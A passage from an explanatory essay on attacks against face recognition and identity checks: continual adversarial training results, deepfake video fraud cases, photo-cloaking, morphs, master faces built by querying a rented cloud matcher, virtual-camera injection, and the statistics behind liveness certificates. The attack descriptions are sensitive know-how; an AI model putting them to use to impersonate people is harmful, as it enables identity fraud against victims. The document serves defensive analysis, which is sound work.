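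They also added a penalty to the training objective. For each picture, it is proportional to the largest distance by which an attack can move the model's scores from their values on the unaltered picture. The earlier method of variation regularization penalizes the distance between two altered versions instead, and that distance is at most twice as large. A theorem motivates the new penalty. If L₁ and L₂ are a model's average losses under two attacks, then with high probability

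L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (d₁ + d₂) + D

where d₁ and d₂ are the average largest distances by which each attack can move the scores, M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the scores, and D allows for estimating the averages from a sample. If M is 1, d₁ is 0.3 and d₂ is 0.2, the losses differ by at most 0.5 plus D.

Unlike the 2022 theorem about expansion functions, this one doesn't require one attack set to contain the other, so it could compare recoloured glasses with a false chin. But a developer still can't calculate the bound for an unknown attack. The theorem also compares two attacks on one fixed model, so it doesn't prove that fine-tuning preserves old defences.

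The main experiment used CIFAR-10. The developer knew about ℓ2 changes at first, then learned about small warps, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring, in that order. The next table shows accuracy against warps. The "mixed" method uses one known attack at a time, favouring those the model resists poorly. The last two columns are for the final update. "Worst case" means the attacker picks the most effective of the four attacks for each picture.

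| Fine-tuning method | Before training on warps | After training on warps | After ℓ∞ update | After recolouring update | Worst-case accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.08% | 54.5% | 11.17% | 3.93% | 2.49% | 3.11 |
| Mixed | 2.08% | 54.27% | 48.07% | 44.81% | 29.44% | 2.34 |
| Mixed, with penalty | 48.23% | 65.14% | 61.55% | 58.5% | 34.92% | 3.35 |
| All known attacks on every picture | 2.08% | 58.67% | 56.68% | 57.53% | 36.02% | 8.45 |

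Training only on the newest attack worked at first, but two updates later the model had lost nearly all its resistance to warps. Training it on warps had also cut its accuracy against ℓ2 changes from 69.7% to 45.45%. With the penalty, the same kind of update reduced that accuracy only from 69.84% to 62.22%. Training on old attacks again prevents much of this forgetting, and a developer who knows how those attacks work can always do so.

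Updates with the mixed method and the penalty took about three hours each, while training from scratch on all four attacks took between 13 and 61 hours. But the penalty roughly doubled the initial training time, from 8.68 to 17.17 hours (another table in the same paper gives 11.15). It therefore saved no time overall, taking 26.86 hours compared with 26.75 for fine-tuning on all known attacks. Its advantage is that more of the training happens before a new attack appears, when a repair isn't yet needed.

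The penalty's effect on attacks the model wasn't trained on may matter more than its effect on the speed of updates. It raised accuracy against warps from 2.08% to 48.23% before the model had trained on any. In the invented timeline, better initial resistance would have reduced the damage on all 34 days, while a faster update could have helped only on the last four.

These results are far from a secure product. After all the updates, an attacker who could choose among four known attacks fooled even the best fine-tuned model on 64% of pictures. The penalty helped much less on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and generally gave no improvement on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small pictures. On both datasets, training from scratch beat fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues mention face authentication as a possible use but didn't test it.

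*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports severe forgetting in a basic system that learned about attacks one after another. Dividing the work among specialized parts of the network brought only modest gains and did little to reduce forgetting. Resampling stored information about earlier data helped more. It therefore seems that researchers can reduce forgetting if they use more training time or storage.

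### Somebody has to notice

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the defender finds out about a new attack. If a criminal finds it first, the operator needs a monitoring system that can spot the attack and produce examples for training. They leave such a system to future work.

A Spanish case from August 2026 shows how much detection can depend on luck. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, which reports the police account, officers in Murcia arrested a man accused of deceiving a company that issues electronic signature certificates. He allegedly appeared in its video calls with forged identity cards while software changed his face in real time to match the photograph on each card. He placed household lamps with coloured bulbs around the room and tilted the cards to imitate the shiny security features of real ones. Police attribute 38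 attempts to him, using the identities of more than 30 people. During one call the software lagged, and the company's staff saw his real face for barely a second.

The glitch identified him, but it may not have been the first warning. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) says the investigation started after the company flagged a series of suspicious requests. Neither report explains what made them suspicious, and police haven't said how many attempts succeeded, so it is unclear whether the company's ordinary monitoring would have been enough without the glitch. But there had been 38 attempts by the time of the arrest, so either some early ones succeeded or the company refused them without stopping him from trying again.

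Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* argues that software for detecting injection attacks could have protected the company, and that organizations without it often have to rely on noticing a moment of lag. Such software might well have helped, because face swapping in video calls was already a known technique. But it might not detect a new technique, and faster computers may remove the lag.

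The warning can also come from outside the system. La Voz de Galicia's *Desarticulan una trama con 37 víctimas que suplantaba identidades para hacer apuestas* (2026) describes a group accused of advertising false jobs and asking applicants for copies of their identity documents and video recordings. The group allegedly used these to pass customer checks and open betting accounts in the applicants' names. Police, who have identified 37 victims, started investigating when one complained that the tax agency had demanded an explanation for betting winnings he had supposedly made in 2024. The article doesn't say whether the checks included face recognition. But even a fast update procedure could not have helped a service that learned of the fraud through a victim's tax affairs.

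### What an update can't repair

Updating the model stops further fraud, but it doesn't undo a loan already taken out with a false signature. The company can revoke the certificate once it knows which one is false. The definition of resilience doesn't measure this damage, because it limits error rates, which count a refused customer and a stolen identity as one error each.

Stolen faces also stay useful for longer than stolen passwords. After a password leak, a service can issue a new password, and the old one stops working there. The job applicants in the betting case can't replace their faces, and anyone with the recordings can try them at other services for years. Updating the recognition model won't solve this, because the model must still accept the real customer's face. The service has to improve its checks that the face is live and that the picture came from its own camera, or also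 require something else, such as an in-person visit.

The records of a successful impersonation also make poor training data. The service has recorded the impersonation as a genuine customer passing a check, so a model trained on the uncorrected record would learn that the impostor's picture shows the customer. The defender has only the altered picture, while most existing training methods also need a correct label or the original. Dai, Xiang and colleagues list this among the open problems and suggest using a detector to pick out suspicious pictures and having a person label a few. The detector would need to withstand attacks too, and Tramèr's result suggests that this will be difficult.

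A person can label only a few examples, while adversarial training usually needs many. The Spanish company had at most 38 attempts from its suspect. Staff may also recognize only the badly executed attempts as fraudulent, so a detector trained on those could learn to detect only masks that slip. Obtaining the fraudster's software would be more useful, because the company could then generate thousands of examples from its own pictures. It would then face the simpler problem, in which the defender knows how the attack works. Police in Murcia seized a laptop, but it was encrypted.

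If a service does learn from the pictures people submit, attackers can submit pictures designed to damage the model, which is called *poisoning*. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes a version in which an attacker tampers with the training data for one update to interfere with what the model learns in later ones. It evaluates six such attacks in 4,480 simulations on handwritten digits and small photographs. Fast, automatic updates give an attacker more chances to try this, so an operator has to weigh updating quickly against leaving time for people to check the data.

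### Altered photographs that can't be updated

Some people have used poisoning to protect themselves from face recognition. Companies collect photographs from the web to build recognition systems, which they may sell to police or the public. Photo-cloaking tools make small changes to a person's pictures before she posts them. The altered pictures are adversarial examples, designed to fool face recognition models that the tool's developers can study. If the tool works, the company's system associates her name with misleading features and fails to recognize her in an ordinary photograph from a street camera.

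Altering photos to defeat facial recognition can look very effective in tests against existing models. In one test, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports reducing recognition accuracy for protected people to 8%, half the accuracy under an earlier method. Fawkes, the best-known tool, had more than 500,000 downloads.

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that data-poisoning tools can't provide lasting protection. Once a company has copied a picture, the user can't change that copy, but the company can try new models on it indefinitely. Faces also change slowly, and they cite evidence that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognize the same person at 30.

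A new version of the tool therefore doesn't restore her protection. Suppose she posts cloaked pictures in 2020 and switches to a better tool in 2022. If a model released in 2021 defeats the cloaking on the first batch, the company can ignore everything she posted later and recognize her from the old pictures. She is protected only if every batch withstands every future model. If each of five batches independently had a 90% chance of lasting, the chance that all five would last would be about 59%.

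Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a second tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each celebrity's pictures as posted online and kept the rest for testing. In each run, they cloaked all of one celebrity's posted pictures at the tool's strongest setting. The facial recognition system then tried to identify that celebrity in unaltered test pictures by finding the posted picture with the nearest embedding. They did this for 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates. These conditions favoured the user, because real people usually have some unaltered pictures online.

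A company could defeat both tools just by waiting:

| Tool | Released | Model that defeated it | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | July 2020 | MagFace | March 2021 |
| LowKey | January 2021 | CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | January 2021 |

MagFace is a face recognition model, and its developers didn't need to know that Fawkes existed. CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted to faces. They knew of no recognition product built on it, so the LowKey result shows only what a company could do.

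A company that doesn't want to wait can use the public cloaking tools to train its model to resist cloaks. The researchers cloaked pictures of half the celebrities and trained a model to identify people from both the cloaked and the original versions. The model recognized all users with high accuracy despite their cloaks, and it was no less accurate on ordinary pictures. The researchers could also detect cloaked pictures almost perfectly. A cloaking tool's developer could prevent this kind of training by giving each user's cloak its own secret random element, if anyone finds a way to make that work, but the company could still wait for a better model. The user can't test her cloak against the company's private model, so she may never learn that it has stopped working. The researchers worry that some people will post photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and they think only legislation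 can protect such people.

With adversarial glasses, the operator has to move first. It can update the model afterwards, but the update comes too late to stop an attacker who has already opened an account or walked through a gate. Being able to respond helps only if the other side's move still matters by then.

An identity-check service that keeps recordings of its checks can run each improved detector on the old ones, much as a recognition company can run a new model on old photographs. The impostor can't improve a face swap that has already been recorded, so the service might discover in June a fraud it missed in January, in time to revoke a certificate or close an account. But the service would have to store recordings of many honest customers' faces, and a thief who stole them would have what the betting group allegedly collected through false job offers.

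## Whether new attacks on face recognition could have been foreseen

The case for quick recovery depends on the assumption that some attacks will always take defenders by surprise. If careful people could have predicted most of the attacks of the past ten years, operators should spend more on prediction and less on repair. The history of face recognition is one way to test this assumption. Researchers had listed ways to attack *biometric* systems, which recognize people by their bodies or behaviour, long before anyone printed adversarial glasses.

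An attack can be new to a defender even if others already know about it. A developer who tests a product only with printed photographs is unprepared for masks, however many papers describe them. Whether an attack could have been foreseen also depends on how detailed the early descriptions were. A warning that someone may tamper with the data is too general to help anyone choose a defence.

### The list of 2001

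The best-known early list comes from Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength*. They used fingerprints as their main example. Jain (2005), in *Biometric Recognition*, summarizes their list as eight things an attacker can do:

1. Present a fake trait, such as an artificial finger, to the sensor.
2. Intercept data and submit it again later.
3. Replace the program that extracts features with one that outputs features of her choice.
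4. Replace genuine features with synthetic ones.
5. Replace the matching program with one that always reports a high score.
6. Change, remove or add stored templates.
7. Alter data on its way between parts of the system.
8. Override the final decision.

In modern face recognition, the features are the embedding and the templates are stored embeddings. In a *replay attack*, an attacker resubmits intercepted data, for example by bypassing the camera and feeding a recording of a customer's face to a bank's software.

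Ratha and colleagues also wrote that unattended remote applications such as e-commerce worried them most. In *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics* (2001), they listed banking and immigration among the activities that could benefit from better security. Injected videos and morphs later became problems in those two areas.

### Hats, light, make-up and masks

Anyone who had read about the printed glasses could have predicted the attack in *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019), which was a new use of a known method. Komkov and Petiushko printed a rectangular pattern and stuck it to a hat to fool ArcFace, which they considered the best public face recognition model at the time. The sticker confused ArcFace in various shooting conditions and worked on other models too. Its success was not guaranteed, because the glasses had fooled an older type of network and more accurate models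 might have resisted such patterns. At first only large companies could afford to train good models, on private data, but by 2019 an attacker could study a strong public one.

Attacks using infrared light may have been harder to foresee. In 2018 the press reported on a cap with small lamps that shine infrared light onto the wearer's face. A camera can register this light but people can't see it, so it is not safe to assume that a guard would notice anything strange enough to fool the software. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) found in *Ethical Testing in the Real World* that the researchers behind the cap had physically tested it on only one person. Those researchers said they had avoided recruiting many volunteers because the light might pose medical risks.

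*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance, describes another attack that projects a calculated pattern of visible light onto a live face. A guard would see the pattern, but no guard is present during a remote identity check.

Attacks with make-up require no calculation. *Biometric Systems and PAD* (Busch, 2018), a set of lecture slides, lists finding someone who looks like the victim and then increasing the resemblance. The usual false-match rate describes strangers paired at random, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses whichever of her hundred acquaintances looks most like the victim and then improves the likeness.

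The defences against photographs made masks a foreseeable next attack. eWeek's *Body Check* (2002) reprints a test of eleven biometric products by the German computer magazine *c't*. One product used a webcam to recognize a computer's owner and unlock the machine. The testers secretly took three photographs of an authorized user, held them up to the webcam on a laptop screen, and gained access after two. An optional "Live-Check" stopped still pictures, but a short video of the user moving his head slightly got past it because, according to the testers, the check made only simple three-dimensional calculations.

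A developer who responded with a better depth check could expect attackers to use something with real depth, such as a mask. *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences* (Roberts, 2006) mentions "facial overlays" among the tricks that had already received plenty of coverage. Defenders therefore had ample warning about masks, but less warning of how many people would try one once passing a remote check could get them unemployment benefits.

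### Two people with one passport

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) opens with a story about a criminal who sees an advert for cheap flights but can't use his passport because the police want him, so he calls a good friend. The paper made known an attack in which the friend applies for a genuine passport with a morph, a picture blended from both their faces. The morph looks enough like the friend to satisfy the officer who handles the application, and enough like the criminal to match his live face when an automated border gate compares it with the picture in the passport's chip.

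Suppose two pictures match when their embeddings are less than 1.1 apart, and the two men's embeddings are 1.4 apart. The men don't match each other, but if the morph's embedding lies about halfway between theirs, it is roughly 0.7 from each and matches both. A threshold that reliably separates two people can therefore still allow a single picture to match both.

The attack was worthwhile because automated gates had taken over from border guards the job of comparing faces with document photographs, and several countries let applicants supply their own printed photograph. It broke the assumption that a genuine document belongs to one person.

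People are poor at spotting morphs. Psychologists at the University of Lincoln asked participants whether a picture showed the person standing in front of them. Participants accepted the morphs about half the time, while a basic computer model correctly identified more than two thirds of them (Medical Xpress, 2019). Criminals have also used morphs. Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe have discovered more than 1,000 passports with morphed photographs. Nobody knows how many other people have passed through unnoticed with such passports.

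Roberts came close to foreseeing morphing attacks in 2006. His list of attacks includes false enrolment, in which someone registers under a faked identity, and he gives passport applications as an example. But in a morphing attack the applicant uses her real identity and only the photograph is false, so checking her birth certificate more carefully would not help.

It would have helped if passport offices had responded to Roberts's warning by taking the photographs themselves. Applicants then couldn't have submitted morphs, even if nobody at the office had heard of morphing. Defenders can sometimes secure a weak point without knowing what attackers will do there. But a government would have had to pay to equip every office and give up the convenience of printed photographs in response to a general worry.

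### Faces that match many people

A *master face* is a face that a system confuses with many people. An attacker who knows nothing about the account holder can try a few such faces and hope that one matches.

The idea behind master face attacks is old. Ratha, Bolle and Connell (2002), in *Biometric perils and patches*, listed "wolves" among the problems common to all pattern recognition systems. A *wolf sample* is an input that a system wrongly matches to several enrolled people. Researchers first used wolf samples against fingerprint systems, according to *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021). *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) then demonstrated the attack on faces. The new element was a generator good enough to make realistic faces. The method repeatedly adjusted the generator's input and kept the faces that matched the most people.

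For a few years, master faces no longer seemed dangerous. Follow-up studies found that they worked on outdated systems but did no better than randomly chosen faces on modern ones. A face designed for one model rarely worked on another, and an attacker usually can't study the target's model.

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, found a way around this. Many companies rent face recognition from a cloud provider such as Amazon, and often say so publicly. An attacker can become a customer of the same provider and get similarity scores for pairs of her own pictures. With enough scores, she can work out how the provider's embeddings are arranged relative to each other, though not the embeddings themselves, because rotating the whole arrangement would leave every score the same. The relative arrangement is enough for the attack, because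 it shows where faces are crowded together. She can then look for a few points with as many faces as possible nearby, and generate a face for each point.

The next table shows the share of people in a standard photograph collection who matched at least one of the attacker's faces. The matching threshold allows one false match in 10,000 random pairs.

| System | Attempts | Random faces | Master faces |
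|---|---|---|---|
| Public model (ElasticFace) | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% |
| Public model (ElasticFace) | 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% |
| Amazon's service | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| Amazon's service | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% |

Across all settings, the largest improvement was a factor of 9.5. The Amazon queries cost about $100, which the attacker pays only once. The faces look like white men but also match women and people of other ethnic groups, so inspecting the faces would not reveal who is at risk.

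An attacker with five attempts on one Amazon-based account would still fail more than 99.8% of the time. The risk is larger when a system compares each face with a whole gallery. If the chance of matching one person is ρ, the chance of matching at least one of N people is

1 − (1 − ρ)^N

For a gallery of 1,000 people and the five-attempt figures for Amazon, this gives 76% with master faces and 39% with random ones. Since random faces reach 39%, the threshold is too loose for such a gallery even without master faces. Paik and colleagues used image files and didn't attack any deployed system, so these rates might be lower against a system with a camera and a check for signs of life. They suggest providers add random noise to the scores they return.

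*Masterface Attacks* (Nazari, 2026), a self-published technical report, gives a much higher figure. Nine embeddings matched 47.2% of the 5,749 people in the same collection of photographs in one configuration of a model called CosFace, but only 0.23% in another. The configurations differed in the software that aligned the faces and in whether the tester rounded the threshold up or down. The model scored about 99.6% on the usual accuracy test in both configurations.

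Rounding can matter this much because accuracy tests are small. If a test contains 300 pairs of strangers and the tester wants a false-match rate of 0.1%, she is allowed 0.3 errors. She has to round to zero or one, and the resulting thresholds may be far apart.

The 47% is probably not typical. Even with full knowledge of a model, Paik and colleagues' ten faces matched only 5% of people in this collection at a false-match rate of one in 1,000. Nazari's description also suggests that the same people were used to search for the faces and to measure the result, which would make the result better than it would be against strangers. The gap between the two configurations is the more useful finding. If others confirm it, an operator could create a serious weakness by changing the alignment software and not see it in the accuracy figures.

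### Video that never passed through the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker often uses a *virtual camera*, a program that other software treats as a real camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions. An impostor can play prepared pictures or videos of the customer, or she can sit in front of a real camera while software replaces her face with the customer's and passes on the altered video. Both versions break the assumption that the video shows what was in front of the lens.

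Remote identity checks made attacks on face recognition worthwhile. The 2002 webcam product protected one computer, and an attacker had to get near it. In a remote check, the attacker uses her own device, can try from anywhere, and may gain a bank account.

According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a live face swap now needs only one public photograph of the victim and a consumer graphics card. The paper tests a defence that asks for random gestures, using 108 live sessions with six participants and 24 impersonated identities. Asking for gestures improved detection overall, though the effect varied with the attack. Swapped faces also took longer to pass the automated gesture check, which gives the defender another clue. Because there were only six participants, the results are better evidence that these clues exist than of how often they would catch an attacker.

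Figures on the growth of injection attacks come mainly from companies that sell protection against them. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* (2026) reports that one such company, iProov, recorded a 741% increase in a year. On Apple's mobile devices, long thought relatively safe, the increase was 1,151%. Attacks therefore rose to about 8 and 12.5 times their earlier levels, but without the starting numbers, the totals could be in the dozens or the millions. The increases may also partly reflect better detection or a larger customer base.

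### Foreseen, but not in full

The next table compares each attack with an earlier description.

| Attack | Demonstration | Earlier description | What the description lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional mask | Reported by 2006 | Fake trait at the sensor (2001) | Any detail about faces |
| Morph | 2014 | False enrolment (2006) | One picture that matches two people |
| Infrared light | 2018 | Fake trait at the sensor (2001) | A disguise that people can't see |
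| Printed hat | 2019 | Printed glasses (2016) | Only the choice of object |
| Master face | 2020 | "Wolves" (2002) | A way to generate realistic faces |
| Injected video | Early 2020s (first systematic test) | Replay past the sensor (2001) | A fake face that can follow instructions |

Injection is the clearest case of a warning that few people followed up. The *c't* testers described replay attacks in 2002 but concentrated on fooling the sensors. They made only a few trials of eavesdropping on the cable between sensor and computer, and reconstructed a fingerprint image from one product's data. The same year, Rila and Mitchell's *Security analysis of smartcard to card reader communications for biometric cardholder authentication* classified threats to the link between a smartcard and its reader. Jain wrote in 2005 that researchers had widely studied fake traits and the protection of stored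 templates, but he didn't include replay.

Some work continued on fingerprints. For example, Ivanov (2012), in *Authentication of Fingerprint Scanners*, developed a way to detect when a scanner's image had been replaced. iProov (2019) warned that an injected recording would pass any test for presentation attacks, because it looks exactly like a genuine video. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street*, the first systematic security assessment of commercial services that check for a live face came only in the early 2020s. It found that leading services often gave more weight to whether the customer performed the right action than to where the video came from, so many attacks succeeded.

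The early lists identified the route but not the arrival of cheap software that could generate a convincing face in real time, so it would be unfair to say that defenders ignored a complete prediction. In 2001 a replay meant submitting data that the attacker had intercepted. An obvious remedy was to ask the user for something unpredictable, because a recording can't respond, and Jain recommended a version of this for fake traits. However, a live face swap can respond to such a request.

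The *c't* testers also proposed having the sensor and computer authenticate each other and encrypt everything they exchange. That would stop a face swap as well as a recording, because a virtual camera wouldn't have the secret key. But a bank can't easily apply this remedy to the ordinary webcams its customers already own. The route is therefore best described as foreseen but barely tested, and the main remedies stopped being adequate when checks moved to customers' own devices and face swaps became cheap.

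The 2001 list deserves only limited credit for foresight, because its eight items cover almost every part of a biometric system and nearly any later attack will fit one of them. For example, it was almost certain that some attack would "override the final decision". Ratha and colleagues deserve more credit for pointing to unattended remote use, because that claim could have been wrong.

### What the physical tests can support

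A defender deciding which predicted attacks to take seriously needs to know how well they work on real people. Albert and colleagues examined seven papers on physical attacks, four on face recognition and three on clothing or patches that hide a person from a camera. One paper didn't give its number of participants, and the other six used 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10 people, 25 in total. Only one reported its participants' race. The participants were often the researchers or their colleagues, and none of the papers discussed consent procedures.

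The numbers allow only weak conclusions. If an attack works on every one of n people chosen at random, the share of the population on which it works is, with 95% confidence, at least

0.05^(1/n)

When an attack succeeds on every participant, the lower 95% confidence bound on its success rate in the population is 5% with one participant, 37% with three, and 74% with ten. Showing with the same confidence that the attack works on at least 95% of people would take 59 participants without a failure. These bounds assume random selection, so they overstate what a test on three colleagues from the same laboratory shows.

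Laboratory testing also limits the evidence. Wang and colleagues' survey cites 26 works for tests in controlled settings and four for tests on complete systems, such as phones, in uncontrolled conditions. Albert and colleagues note that researchers may be unable to publish unsuccessful attacks, so the published record probably makes physical attacks look more reliable than they are.

For the operator of a door lock, a single successful attack can largely be treated as proof of a weakness, because a gang can send whichever member the attack works on. But a protester who wants to avoid recognition can't choose a different face. Albert and colleagues report that advocates had approached several of them about using such attacks in dangerous situations, where relying on a success rate measured on one researcher could be disastrous.

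Small tests are therefore enough to justify adding an attack to a list, but they are a poor guide to how much to spend defending against it. This limits foresight, because defenders already had long lists of attacks and mainly lacked a way to rank them.

### Ways of looking ahead

Listing attack points takes little effort, and it identified injection about twenty years before the first systematic test. The lists have also had some influence. Busch (2017), in *Biometric Systems and PAD*, says that work by Ratha and colleagues inspired the attack diagram in an international standard on presentation attacks. But longer lists aren't necessarily more useful. Roberts describes a successor with 20 attack points and 22 vulnerabilities, and complains that such models had become too complex for practitioners. He suggests analysing attackers, routes and weaknesses separately, then judging the risk of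 each. This would help set priorities if data on the risks are available.

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The *c't* testers did something similar from outside. They deliberately kept to obvious methods and still fooled every product that worked well enough to test. They also say that two German institutes had searched for weaknesses the year before and never published the results, which the magazine blames on pressure from manufacturers. If a red team's report stays secret, it may help one company, but the rest of the industry can't learn from it.

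WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, describes two recent experiments by Jake Moore, an adviser at the company. He opened a real bank account with an AI-generated face, then told the bank, which closed off that method. He also had himself added to a face recognition watchlist at a London station and walked through while software put Tom Cruise's face over his in the camera feed. The system never flagged him. The bank test found a weakness that criminals could have used. The station test is less worrying, because a wanted person would first need a way to alter the station's video. Both were demonstrations by one person whose employer sells security. They used known kinds of attack and show that such attacks can still work on systems in use.

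*Bounties* are payments to outsiders who report a working attack. They bring in people with different skills, and the company pays only for results. The phishing contest of 2021 showed how well this can work, but people look for the attacks that the rules reward. If a company pays for masks and photographs that fool its camera, nobody has a reason to report that a virtual camera bypasses it. To find new kinds of attack, the company would have to reward any unauthorized acceptance, however it was achieved, and allow researchers to test the whole service. It also couldn't conclude much from a lack of reports, because people who fail don't submit them.

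The prospects of automated search are the hardest to judge. In the 2026 master-face research by Nazari and by Paik and colleagues, people chose a target, such as covering as many embeddings as possible, and a conventional optimizer searched for the best points. It found faces that no person would have thought of, but all were instances of an attack researchers already knew. The new idea in the attack by Paik and colleagues, that an attacker can rent the same service as her target, came from people who looked at how companies buy face recognition.

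An AI agent, which can plan a task and write and run its own programs, could in principle make that kind of discovery too. It could read a supplier's documentation, find that two companies share a matching service, and test whether this helps an attacker. But a high number of successful attacks wouldn't show that the agent had found a new kind, since 500 new patterns for a printed hat are all the same kind of attack. A new kind of attack should break an assumption that the existing tests rely on, so that a defence against all the known attacks would still fail.

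Testing agents on past cases is difficult because a model trained on recent text has probably read about morphs and face swaps. A fair test would be to ask a model trained only on text from before 2014 how a wanted person might get through an automated gate. Alternatively, researchers could give a new product to both a current agent and a human red team, then have specialists judge the findings without knowing which of the two produced them.

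### Evidence that would settle the question

The cases in the table can't show how often attacks are foreseeable. All of them became well known, and anyone who searches the older literature for a predecessor already knows what to look for. With enough old papers and a loose enough standard, such a search would find a predecessor for almost any attack.

Predictions written down in advance would avoid this. Before launching a service, an operator could deposit a dated list of the attacks it expects. For each one, the operator would state the point of attack, the assumption the attack would break, and the cost at which it would become worthwhile. An entry such as "a live face swap through a virtual camera, once the software runs on a home computer" would be specific enough to count, while "replay past the sensor" would be too vague. After five years, independent judges could compare the list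 with what had happened, without knowing which operator had written it.

The judges would need to count predictions that never came true as well as attacks that nobody predicted. An operator that lists 300 attacks and suffers three of them was thorough, but it could not practically have prepared for all 300. The judges would also need better records of real attacks than exist now, including when each kind first succeeded, how the operator noticed, how much was lost, and whether the operator had tested for it.

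If most losses came from attacks that operators had listed but not tested, the money should go into testing, which could prevent many surprises. If most came from attacks that no one had listed, better lists would achieve little, and the case for abstention and fast recovery would be much stronger. If operators had listed the attacks but misjudged when they would become cheap, they should track the price of the necessary tools, such as the hardware for a live face swap, and repeat their tests whenever it falls.

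## Whether a product certificate says anything about new attacks

Most buyers cannot make masks and test a product themselves, so they ask the seller for a laboratory's certificate. Many of these certificates are based on ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing how well a product detects presentation attacks such as photographs and masks. A certificate is evidence about the attacks the laboratory tried, but it is evidence about new attacks only if products that stop the known ones also tend to stop others.

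### How a laboratory tests a product

The standard groups attacks into *species*. Two fakes belong to the same species if the attacker makes them in the same way, for example by printing photographs on matt paper or casting silicone masks. A test usually runs as follows:

1. The laboratory records the product's version and settings, including how suspicious a picture must look before the product rejects it.
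2. It chooses the species to try.
3. It makes the photographs, videos or masks, with volunteers as the victims.
4. Testers show each fake to the camera repeatedly and note whether the product accepts it.
5. Genuine users go through the same check, because a product that rejected everybody would stop every attack.

The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks in one species that the product wrongly classifies as a live person. Laboratories calculate it separately for each species, because an average could hide a high error rate for the species an attacker would choose. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the product wrongly classifies as attacks. A stricter setting lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER, so neither rate is very informative alone. As *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks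 based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) explains, testers can therefore report the BPCER at a fixed APCER, such as 5%.

An attacker also has to look like the victim. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, therefore uses a rate for the whole system, the *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR). If a mask passes the check for a live person 30% of the time and matches the victim 40% of the time, and the two results are independent, its IAPAR is 12%.

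ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test and report, but it doesn't set a pass mark or a fixed list of species. Certification schemes add those. They usually have several levels, and the higher levels assume an attacker with more time, skill and money. The numbering differs between schemes, so a buyer can't assume that Level 2 from one laboratory is equivalent to Level 2 from another.

A FIDO Alliance (2024) certificate for iProov's product Dynamic Liveness gives an IAPAR of 0.00%, a false acceptance rate of 0.021% and a false rejection rate of 0.14%. It also lists the laboratory, the version of the requirements (4.0) and an expiry date in January 2028, three and a half years after issue. It doesn't give the number of attacks tested or describe them, so a buyer can't tell how much to trust the 0.00%.

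### What 150 failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers show a product one species of mask 150 times and it rejects every attempt. If the mask's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 150 failures in a row is (1 − p)^150. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2.0%

The true rate could therefore be as high as 2%. At that rate, a fraudster would have an even chance of getting in within about 35 tries, so the operator still needs to limit attempts. A single success among the 150 would have raised that upper bound to about 3.1%.

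Real attempts are rarely independent. If testers use ten masks 15 times each, a badly made mask may fail all 15 times. In the extreme case where each mask either always works or never does, the 150 attempts provide only as much information as ten, and the bound rises to 26%. The number of volunteers can thus matter more than the number of attempts. According to the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), a 2017 draft raised the number of subjects in attack tests from 4 to 10. In the same extreme case, that change would have lowered the bound from 53% to 26%.

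An untested species has no attempts to put into the formula, so its success rate could be anything up to 100%. Pooling results from other species doesn't lower that limit. Six species with 150 failed attempts each give 900 failures and a bound of about 0.3%, but this bound applies only to an attacker who picks one of those six at random.

A statistician could instead treat the species as the sample. If a laboratory drew six at random from all the species that attackers will ever use, and the product stopped all six, the statistician could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 39% of all such species would beat it. This guarantee is weak, and the laboratory can't draw such a sample, because it has to choose from attacks that people already know about.

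Testers can get some indirect evidence about new attacks by keeping some of the attacks in a test secret. NIST (2023) measured how accurately software detects presentation attacks in ordinary pictures and video. According to ID R&D, a company that sells such software, NIST told participants about some of the attacks and withheld others so that they couldn't tune their products to the test. If a product does as well on the secret attacks as on the disclosed ones, its developers have at least done more than tune it to the attacks they knew about. But the secret attacks were still physical, and the company notes that NIST didn't include injected images.

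### Certificates and injection attacks

Injection attacks bypass the camera, so none of the species in a presentation test covers them. According to ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*, ISO/IEC 30107-3 had long been the benchmark for presentation attacks, but injection attacks had no corresponding standard. A product could therefore hold a valid certificate and have no defence against a virtual camera.

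Good results in presentation tests may even have pushed attackers towards injection. Kévin Carta, director of the French laboratory CLR Labs, argued this in a talk described in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. He said the best products easily recognize a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

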